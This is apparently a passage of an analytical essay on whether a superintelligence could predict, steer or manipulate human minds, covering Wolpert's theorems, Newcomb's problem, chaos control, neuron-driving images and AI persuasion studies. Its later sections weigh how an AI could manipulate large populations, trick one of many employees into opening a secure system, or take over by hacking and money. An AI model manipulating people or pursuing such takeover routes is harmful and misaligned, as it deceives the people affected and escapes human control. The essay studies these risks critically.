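The problem arises because the forecast is a physical event in the universe it describes. Chris Dorst credits Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers with emphasising this in 2010, in his paper *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*. An observer outside the universe could calculate that the superintelligence will print "red" and that the box will then flash green. That calculation would stay correct because nothing inside the universe would react to it.

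The superintelligence may even be able to make the same calculation. Rummens (2022) points out in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* that a predictor can hold a correct forecast in its memory as long as it doesn't reveal it. Suppose its program makes it print "red" whenever no printed answer would be right. It can work out that it will print "red" and that the box will flash green. But if it printed "green", the box would flash red, so it can't truthfully announce the answer it has worked out.

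Rummens was replying to Victor Gijsbers, who thinks every case of the paradox comes from *undecidability*, the impossibility of any procedure that answers every question of a certain kind. The best-known example is Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one could, somebody could write another program that uses it to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, much like the box. Rummens accepts that Gijsbers has found one case in which undecidability is essential, but says other cases involve nothing undecidable. The predictor that prints "red" by default seems to be one of them.

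Ismael gives a different explanation. The laws fix a future event only given everything that could affect it, and nobody inside the universe can know all of that in advance. Influences travel at up to the speed of light, so an event in the woman's kitchen on Friday could depend on anything within four light days of the kitchen on Monday. That region extends more than twenty times as far as Neptune, and light from its edge won't reach the kitchen until Friday.

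This rules out an absolute guarantee, but it seems a poor explanation of why the predictor fails, since the box works the same way whatever is happening beyond Neptune. Dorst makes a similar objection to blaming imprecise measurement, because one could build a box that small errors don't affect. His own explanation is that laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, so a predictor may be unable to know them before the box flashes.

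Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we need not deny that a perfect predictor is possible. It makes no sense to say "I correctly predict that you will have eggs tomorrow, and because I've told you, you won't." Their view seems the most sensible one. A perfect predictor can exist in the same universe as a box that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do, as long as the predictor never has to tell the box its forecast.

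### Wolpert's theorems

In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), the physicist David Wolpert proves a more general limit that doesn't need a contrary person or box. He defines an *inference device* as anything with a *setup*, such as the question someone asks it, and a *conclusion*, which is yes or no. Both are part of the history of the universe. A device *infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The answer must be correct in every history with this setup that the laws of physics allow. The definition covers devices that observe, remember or control things as well as those that predict them.

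For a simple example, take a universe with only four possible histories and a machine that forecasts which job the woman will take.

| History | Question | Machine's answer | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Will she go abroad? | Yes | Goes abroad |
| 2 | Will she go abroad? | No | Stays |
| 3 | Will she stay? | Yes | Stays |
| 4 | Will she stay? | No | Goes abroad |

The machine is right in all four histories, so it infers her choice. Wolpert's first theorem, which he calls a "Laplace's demon theorem", says that every device has something it can't infer. The proof is a *diagonal argument*, which turns the device's answers back on the device itself. Ask the machine, "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it says yes, its answer isn't no, so it is wrong. If it says no, its answer is no, so it is wrong again. Writing yes as 1 and no as −1, a correct answer Y would have to satisfy

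Y = −Y,

and neither 1 nor −1 does.

The question doesn't have to mention the machine. If a lamp across the street lights up at noon when the machine has answered yes and stays off when it has answered no, the machine can't correctly answer "Will the lamp be off at noon?" either.

Wolpert's proof makes no assumptions about physics. It holds in a finite universe without chaos, and for a machine that can outdo any possible computer or send signals faster than light. It would hold even if someone had given the machine the correct answer in advance. A second machine could correctly predict the first one's output, but the two together also count as a device, and there is something the pair can't infer.

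His second theorem is about two devices that try to infer each other. It assumes that the question someone asks one device never restricts which question they can ask the other. Suppose Bob and Alice are superintelligences. Someone asks Bob, "Will Alice say yes?" and asks Alice, "Will Bob say no?"

| Bob says | Alice says | Is Bob right? | Is Alice right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
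| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Each time, exactly one of them is right. If Bob is right about Alice 90 per cent of the time, she can be right about him only 10 per cent of the time. So two rival superintelligences can't both predict each other perfectly. But the theorem doesn't rule out a superintelligence inferring everything the woman does, as long as she can't also infer what it does.

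Wolpert concludes that even a clockwork universe couldn't contain an intellect that reliably predicts the universe's whole future. His theorems still allow a device that is right about a given person's next choice, and the machine in the first table always forecasts hers correctly. That would be impossible only if she reacted to the machine's answer as the box does, or were connected to the machine in some similar way. The theorems also concern guarantees, so a machine that makes one mistake in a million forecasts can fail Wolpert's test and still be an extremely good forecaster.

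### Secret forecasts and forecasts that come true when announced

The simplest way for a forecaster to avoid the paradox is to keep the forecast secret, but it's hard to use a forecast without revealing it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, and may start to drive more carefully. Similarly, if the woman's home employer gives up on her because a machine has forecast that she will go abroad, she may notice and guess why.

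A forecaster who has to speak can allow for the effect of the announcement. If g(p) is what will happen after the forecaster announces p, a true announcement has to satisfy

g(p) = p.

Mathematicians call such a value a *fixed point*. If the forecast can only be "abroad" or "home", the woman could respond in four ways. She might go abroad whatever she hears, or stay home whatever she hears, and in either case only one of the two forecasts is true. If she always does what the forecaster predicts, either forecast will be true when announced. If she always does the opposite, there is no fixed point, and the forecaster can't announce a true forecast.

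Forecasts with more possible values often have a fixed point, a value that is still correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct election forecast even though the forecast changes how people vote. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if there were no poll, but loses one point for every four points by which the published figure exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 would be wrong, because he would then get only 57.5. But if the pollster announces 58, the candidate loses two points and gets 58.

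If the result changes smoothly with the announced forecast, there is always a fixed point, meaning a forecast that equals the result it produces. A forecast of 0 per cent can't be too high and a forecast of 100 per cent can't be too low, so the forecast and the result must be equal at one of those values or somewhere between them.

Scriven replied that real voters may not respond smoothly. Suppose that the candidate would get 54 per cent, but six points' worth of voters desert him as soon as he is forecast to win. The candidate then gets 48 if the pollster announces anything above 50, and 54 otherwise, so no announcement is correct. If only three points' worth of voters would desert him, the pollster could correctly announce 51.

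The forecaster could also tell the woman the *probability* that she will go abroad. If her chance of going falls steadily from 90 per cent when the announced figure is 0 to 40 per cent when it is 100, an announcement of 60 per cent is accurate. Scriven thinks that a contrary person can defeat these forecasts too, by doing something 100 − r per cent of the time when the forecast is r per cent. But a forecast of 50 per cent would still be accurate. To make every forecast wrong, she needs a rule that makes her chance of going jump at some figure, such as staying if the figure is above 50 and going otherwise.

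To find a fixed point, a prediction that stays true after the person hears it, the forecaster has to know how the person would react to each possible announcement, which an ordinary forecast doesn't require. If there are several fixed points, the forecaster can choose which one to bring about.

### Newcomb's predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about prediction around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A predictor offers you two boxes, a closed one and an open one containing $1,000. You can take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

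Some people say you should take only the closed box, because those who do nearly always leave with a million. Others say you should take both, because the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and taking both gets you an extra thousand either way.

The puzzle is often told with an infallible predictor, which makes it sound as if it needs something like Laplace's demon. But suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. On average, people who take only the closed box get

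p × 1,000,000 dollars,

and people who take both get

(1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000 dollars.

If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box pays 900,000 dollars on average, and taking both pays 101,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The argument for taking both doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. So the two sides disagree about a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time in nearly the same way as they do about a perfect one. The main difference is that with a perfect predictor, nobody ever leaves with 1,001,000 dollars or with nothing.

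The 90 per cent accuracy must hold separately for people who take one box and people who take both. If nine people in ten take only the closed box, a predictor that always forecasts that choice is right 90 per cent of the time overall. But it is wrong about everyone who takes both, and they all leave with 1,001,000 dollars. A predictor that could tell the two groups apart might not need to know anything about their neurons, since many people have a settled opinion about the puzzle and will explain it if asked.

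The closed lid also keeps the forecast secret. If the box were made of glass, a contrary person could take both boxes when she saw the million inside, and only that box when she saw it was empty. The predictor would then be wrong whatever it forecast, however much it knew about her brain. But to prove it wrong when the box was empty, she would have to give up the 1,000 dollars in the other box, and most people would probably rather have the money.

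## Whether reading and predicting a mind would allow controlling it

According to Premise 5, someone who could predict the woman's response to every possible message could search for one that makes her take a particular job. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, only forecasts a choice and then leaves the person to make it.

The search can fail even if every prediction is right, because there may be no message that would work. If she is determined to go abroad, a superintelligence working for the employer in her home town might consider a billion emails and correctly predict that she would turn down the job after reading any of them. Astronomers, similarly, can forecast eclipses very accurately but can't prevent them.

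It's also possible to control something without predicting it in detail. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather or who will open a window. It measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Engineers call this *feedback*. The controller measures the result, compares it with the goal and corrects the difference. The designer of a thermostat only needs to predict that heating will make the room warmer.

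Control comes in degrees, and one way to measure it is by how much the controller changes the odds. If the woman had a 20 per cent chance of staying and a phone call from the home employer raises it to 60, the caller has some, but far from complete, control over her choice. If she would have stayed anyway, the call did not affect her choice, however good the forecast behind it was.

### One message or constant correction

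AI Impacts describes a kind of story in which a superintelligence says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, starting a chain of events that ends with the superintelligence's nanofactories killing everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because chaos would make some step in the chain unpredictable. That seems right, though few people's worries about AI depend on such a plan.

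Controlling a chaotic system is much easier with feedback than without it. Suppose errors in some part of the woman's brain activity double every 0.4 seconds, as they do in EEG recordings of seizures. Without correction, they would double 150 times in a minute, growing by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. If a controller measured and corrected the activity five times a second, each error would grow by a factor of only 1.4 between corrections.

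Ordinary manipulation also relies on feedback. A good salesman watches the customer's face and changes the subject when he sees a frown, so he doesn't need to predict the frown.

### Steering a chaotic system

Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would learn to control unstable processes, including the weather, with small pushes in the right places. The physicist Freeman Dyson later called this a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic system would only produce a different chaotic motion. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* (Dubé and Després, 2000) describes Dyson's view as the usual one until 1990, when Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to do much of what von Neumann had wanted.

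Their method works because a chaotic system keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil balanced on its point, so the system soon drifts away. The controller waits until the system comes near the chosen pattern, then keeps making tiny adjustments to cancel the drift.

One of Dubé and Després's examples is the rule

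next x = r × x × (1 − x),

which is chaotic when r is 3.8. If x is exactly 1 − 1/3.8, or about 0.7368, the rule gives the same number back. But near that value, each step multiplies any error by −1.8. If x is 0.0001 too high, it will be 0.00018 too low after one step and 0.00032 too high after two, and after about fifteen steps the error will be as large as the system's normal swings.

Now let the controller adjust r slightly. Raising r by an amount δr raises the next value of x by x(1 − x)δr, or about 0.194 δr. To cancel the error, the controller needs

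0.194 δr = 1.8 × 0.0001, so δr ≈ 0.0009.

That is about 0.025 per cent of r. In Dubé and Després's simulation, changes of at most 0.1 per cent held the system to a chosen pattern for 2,000 steps at a time. They could also switch the system between patterns that repeated after one, two, four, five or seven steps.

Chaos makes a system easier to control with small adjustments. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) explains that when a system already has a stable rhythm, small adjustments change that rhythm only slightly. People are probably similar. If a woman is evenly torn between two jobs, a small nudge at the right moment might settle the matter, but if she has firmly decided, it would take a large one. So the most predictable choices are often the hardest to change with a well-chosen word.

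Experimenters have used the method to control a vibrating metal ribbon, lasers and chemical reactions. Dubé and Després also cite early work on irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures, but report that enthusiasm about applying it to the brain had given way to scepticism by 1999. Brains are noisy, and noise can push a system outside the range in which the controller works. The system's properties may also drift, so the controller has to keep re-estimating them. It can also take a long time for the system to come close enough to the target. In the example above, x comes within 0.0001 of the target only about once in several thousand steps.

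The method is also limited to selecting patterns that the system already passes close to. By analogy, a controller that worked this way might keep the woman thinking that she ought to live near her father, which she often thinks anyway, but it couldn't make her believe that she was Napoleon.

### What it would take to steer a brain

According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic brain would require adding signals of the same sort as the disturbances that the chaos amplifies, and doing so faster than the Lyapunov time, before the errors get too large. If chaos amplifies the random motion of molecules in the brain, AI Impacts argues, the corrections would have to be microscopic and made at particular places inside it more than once a second. It concludes that complete control of a human brain is impossible.

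It allows for one exception, in which a non-chaotic scale stops molecular noise from spreading. The disturbances that matter would then come from the person's surroundings, which somebody else might control.

The conclusion is too strong even without this exception, because a controller doesn't have to cancel a disturbance at the scale where it began. Since the 1940s, physiologists have used a *voltage clamp* to hold a neuron's membrane at a chosen voltage. When ion channels open at random and the voltage starts to change, the circuit supplies the current needed to restore it, without any information about which channels opened. A superintelligence with a tiny machine beside every neuron might do the same throughout a brain, correcting each error after it reached a neuron but before it spread to others. No known law of physics seems to rule this out, though the machines would need enough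 power to stimulate neurons as well as record them. But the machines would then control when each neuron fired, and it's doubtful whether the resulting thoughts would still be the woman's.

Complete control through her senses would be harder. In 1956 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby pointed out that a controller needs roughly as many different responses as there are disturbances to cancel. Suppose that noise adds one unpredictable bit to each of the brain's 86 billion neurons every hundred seconds, or 860 million bits a second in total. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. The noise figure is only illustrative, but if it is roughly right, someone who controlled everything she saw could cancel only a few per cent of the noise.

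However, a controller who wants her to take a particular job only has to determine which of the two jobs she chooses, not control all her spikes. That choice is a single bit, and the controller has all week to determine it.

Some critics of the argument from chaos reply that if tiny differences have large effects, someone who knows the system well enough can steer it with tiny inputs. The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke demonstrates this. The usual answer is that steering requires constant access. AI Impacts makes the same point about the weather, which people can influence by seeding clouds, but only if they adjust their inputs every day. If the woman left her phone at home and spent a few days walking in the mountains, a controller that relied on messages would lose track of her state of mind, and her thoughts would start to diverge from the ones it was steering her towards.

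AI Impacts suggested checking how well the most capable human brainwashers have done, but had not done so itself. The Korean War provides some evidence. Chinese and North Korean captors held thousands of Americans, some for more than two years, and tried to convert many of them to communism. About 4,400 went home at the end of the war and 21 refused to. Dozens of captured airmen signed false confessions that they had dropped germ bombs, and retracted the confessions after their release. The captors had considerable power over what their prisoners did, but they lost most of it when the prisoners left.

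However, a controller sometimes needs only brief access. Once the woman has signed a contract and sold her flat, she may go abroad even if she has started to regret it. Someone who reveals a password or transfers money may likewise regret it too late to undo the effects.

### Images that drive chosen neurons

The most precise control researchers have achieved through an animal's senses is over neurons in the visual system. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo tried to strongly activate chosen sites in V4, a visual area of the cortex, in three macaques. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, which reuses data of this kind, describes the procedure. The monkeys saw 640 images of objects, such as cars and faces, on random backgrounds while electrodes recorded the activity of their neurons. The researchers used an artificial neural network called AlexNet to build a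 model that predicted how strongly each site would respond to a new image. A program then altered the pixels of an image until the model predicted a very strong response.

The resulting images looked like abstract patterns, and on average the sites responded about 40 per cent more strongly to them than to natural images. The team also had some success in making one site respond strongly while keeping its neighbours quiet.

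This is close to what premise 5 describes, since a good predictive model allowed the researchers to search for an input with the effect they wanted. Later experiments have repeated the approach. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes designing several different images that all excited the same mouse neuron. For comparison, the researchers randomly altered the image that excited the neuron most. The altered images were closer to that image, pixel for pixel, than the designed ones were, but excited the neuron only 55 per cent as strongly. So the model had identified which changes affected the neuron's response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* extends the search to images that should activate a neuron as little as possible.

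Feedback from the brain can replace a predictive model of it. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments in which a monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second, and a program used one neuron's firing rate as the image's score. The program then generated new images based on the highest-scoring ones and repeated the process. It could find images that excited the neuron without first learning to predict the neuron's responses.

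*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the general approach as non-invasive control over brain activations. The control itself is non-invasive, but the researchers still needed electrodes in the animals' brains to find out what each neuron responded to. The control was also brief and statistical. In the macaque data, researchers measured each response over a tenth of a second and averaged it over 31 to 51 showings of the image.

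Neurons in V4 are also only a few connections away from the eye. A choice between jobs depends on memories, moods and other people, and nobody has designed an image that makes a person decide a particular way. Some research has moved a little closer to emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images made to activate models of the human amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. The models' responses don't establish that the images would have the same effect on a person.

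### How well AI persuades people

AI systems can already change people's opinions without any brain data. Changing an opinion is much closer to controlling a decision than driving a neuron's activity is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

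In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told which they were talking to. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average change in opinion |
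|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with an AI to practise against | 9.7 points |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | 13 to 14 points |

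The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for most groups. None of the 318 individual estimates for human persuaders was convincingly higher than the AI average.

Speed and volume seem to explain most of the difference. The AI systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at about the same speed and length as the debaters, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

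Little of this advantage comes from reading minds. The AI could use each person's replies, but its main strength was producing a great many arguments, some of which presumably suited the person. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had already suggested other advantages that don't require deep insight into anyone. An AI system can write many versions of a message and choose the best, it never gets tired, and it costs less than a person.

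The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation. A single conversation therefore usually influences people only temporarily, though nobody yet knows what regular conversations over several years would do.

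### An average is not a command

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. That is a remarkable result for a 14-minute chat, but the AI still failed to persuade more than half of them. These were also mostly opinions about public policy, which people can change without consequences for themselves, while the woman would have to live with her decision.

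An average also hides differences between people. An average change of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that one person in five moved 65 and nobody else moved. A persuader that wanted to control one person would need to know whether that person would move.

This matters much less to someone who wants to influence a large population. The AI converted about 16 more opponents per hundred than the human persuaders did. If that held for a million conversations, the AI would convert over 160,000 more people, and a persuader who cared only about the total wouldn't need to know who they were.

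It's also much easier to find *somebody* who will do something than to make a chosen person do it. Suppose that fifty employees can each open a secure system and that each has a 5 per cent chance of falling for a trick. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one of them falls for it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent.

The chance might be lower in practice, because an employee who notices the trick may warn the others. But a company can be easy to manipulate even if nearly all its employees are hard to manipulate.

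### Could it make any given person do anything?

The strongest claim about risk is that a superintelligence could completely control anyone it could talk to. Nearly every limit on reading and predicting minds counts against this claim.

A superintelligence that interacted with a person only through a screen would have her words, her face and her past behaviour, but very little information about the state of her brain. Getting more would require instruments in or around her head, and anyone who can install those without her consent already has a great deal of power over her.

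The most direct approach is to emulate her brain and test different messages on the copy, but the computation required is a problem. Testing 1,000 messages with 1,000 simulated weeks each would take a large AI data centre about four days if 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to simulate a brain. It would take about 11 years at the 10¹⁸ operations a second that the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap gives for spiking neurons, or 110 years at the 10¹⁹ that the roadmap's method seems to imply. A more efficient search would need far fewer simulations, and a superintelligence might have far more computing power.

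Noise and chaos would remain however much computing power the superintelligence had, so its simulations would give only the odds of each response. If no message had a nearly 100 per cent chance of producing the response it wanted, it couldn't be sure of success. It could improve its chances by watching the person's reactions and trying again, but she might notice what it was doing and become contrary or stop replying.

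AI Impacts argues that if a person can't be emulated, a superintelligence couldn't manipulate them by testing messages on an emulation. It also thinks that *adversarial attacks*, meaning images or texts designed to trigger a particular response, are less likely to work if the exact response is inherently unpredictable. These are good arguments against total control, but weaker ones against manipulation. An emulation that gave only accurate odds could still show that one message had a 70 per cent chance of working and another had a 40 per cent chance. The experiments on V4 also show that designed images can work well on average even though individual responses vary.

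It's very unlikely that a superintelligence could talk everyone into doing whatever it wanted. It could probably get most people to do some things they would normally refuse to do, but a human with a gun or enough money can do that too.

### Could it reliably manipulate large numbers of people?

A more modest claim is that a superintelligence could reliably influence large groups, for instance by changing the result of an election or persuading many people to trust it. The limits on reading brains hardly affect this claim, because the necessary data are what people write, watch and buy, and existing language models can do the computing.

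Unpredictable individuals wouldn't prevent a superintelligence from controlling a large group. If each of a million people independently has a 60 per cent chance of responding to a message, the number who respond will nearly always be within about 1,500 of 600,000. Noise in their brains would then make almost no difference to the total. Events that affect everyone at once, such as a scandal or a war, are a much bigger source of uncertainty.

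Prediction could improve a good deal. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best forecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than the rest were about events 100 days away. The best probably hadn't considered vastly more factors than the rest, so moderate improvements in method may make predictions much more accurate. People's mental simulations typically involve about three causes and six steps, while a computer model can have thousands of variables.

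Sotala also cites research on which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters do, but clinical psychologists, parole officers and personnel selectors tend not to. The second group all judge people, and they do poorly partly because they seldom get quick, clear feedback on whether they were right. An AI system that talks to millions of people a day could get that feedback on a scale no human has. It might therefore improve much more at predicting people than at tasks humans already do well.

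The most important limits are social. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI has to reach people before it can persuade them, and that platforms may introduce stricter identity checks. Their participants were also paid, and few voters would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger unpaid. Rival campaigns could use the same systems. But these limits don't make large-scale manipulation impossible, and many of them depend on choices that governments and companies have yet to make.

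### Could it take over without reading anyone's mind?

The third claim is that a superintelligence could take control of the world by other means. In the woman's case, if her home employer had the foreign job cancelled, she would probably stay, whatever she was thinking. A superintelligence might similarly gain control by breaking into computers, making money or developing new weapons, without needing to know what any particular person was thinking.

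The companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that machines could think much faster than people, never sleep, and copy themselves. It argues that being far better than humans at just one or two things might give them a decisive advantage, because human groups have often dominated others with relatively small advantages in technology or strategy.

Unlike limits on measuring or emulating a brain, the general limits on prediction are relevant to this claim, because any plan for taking over the world would have to deal with markets, weather, accidents and other people's reactions. AI Impacts uses three games to illustrate how much intelligence can help with different kinds of task. Most people already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so more intelligence wouldn't improve their play. In chess, computers have been better than the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can predict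 where the ball will be after more than a few bounces, which limits how well any player can plan the next shot. If taking over the world is more like pinball than chess, a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect.

The usual reply is that good pinball players control the ball without trying to predict its bounces. They catch it on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that will bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. AI Impacts itself says a machine could beat humans by reacting faster or avoiding the most chaotic areas. People deal with chaos in similar ways elsewhere; for example, farmers build reservoirs because they can't forecast rain a month ahead.

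Critics also say that the argument from chaos would rule out much of what humans have already done. Humans plan in the same unpredictable world as a superintelligence would, and they have still built cities and landed on the Moon. Anyone arguing that chaos would protect humanity would have to show that people have already found nearly all of the regularities worth exploiting. That seems very unlikely, given how fast science is still advancing.

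Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a more careful argument. They think intelligence helps less with long-term goals because success at them depends on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive abilities than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, human leaders advised by narrow AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this. It says the data could also be explained by leaders being chosen partly for other qualities, such as charisma. It adds that many things humans do badly aren't inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos.

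None of this shows that a takeover would succeed. The Spanish conquistadors, the companion site's historical example, succeeded partly because of smallpox and large armies of local allies, not only because of superior technology and planning. A superintelligence would likewise depend on computers, electricity and, at least at first, people willing to work for it. Its ability to read minds would have very little to do with whether humans could deny it those things.
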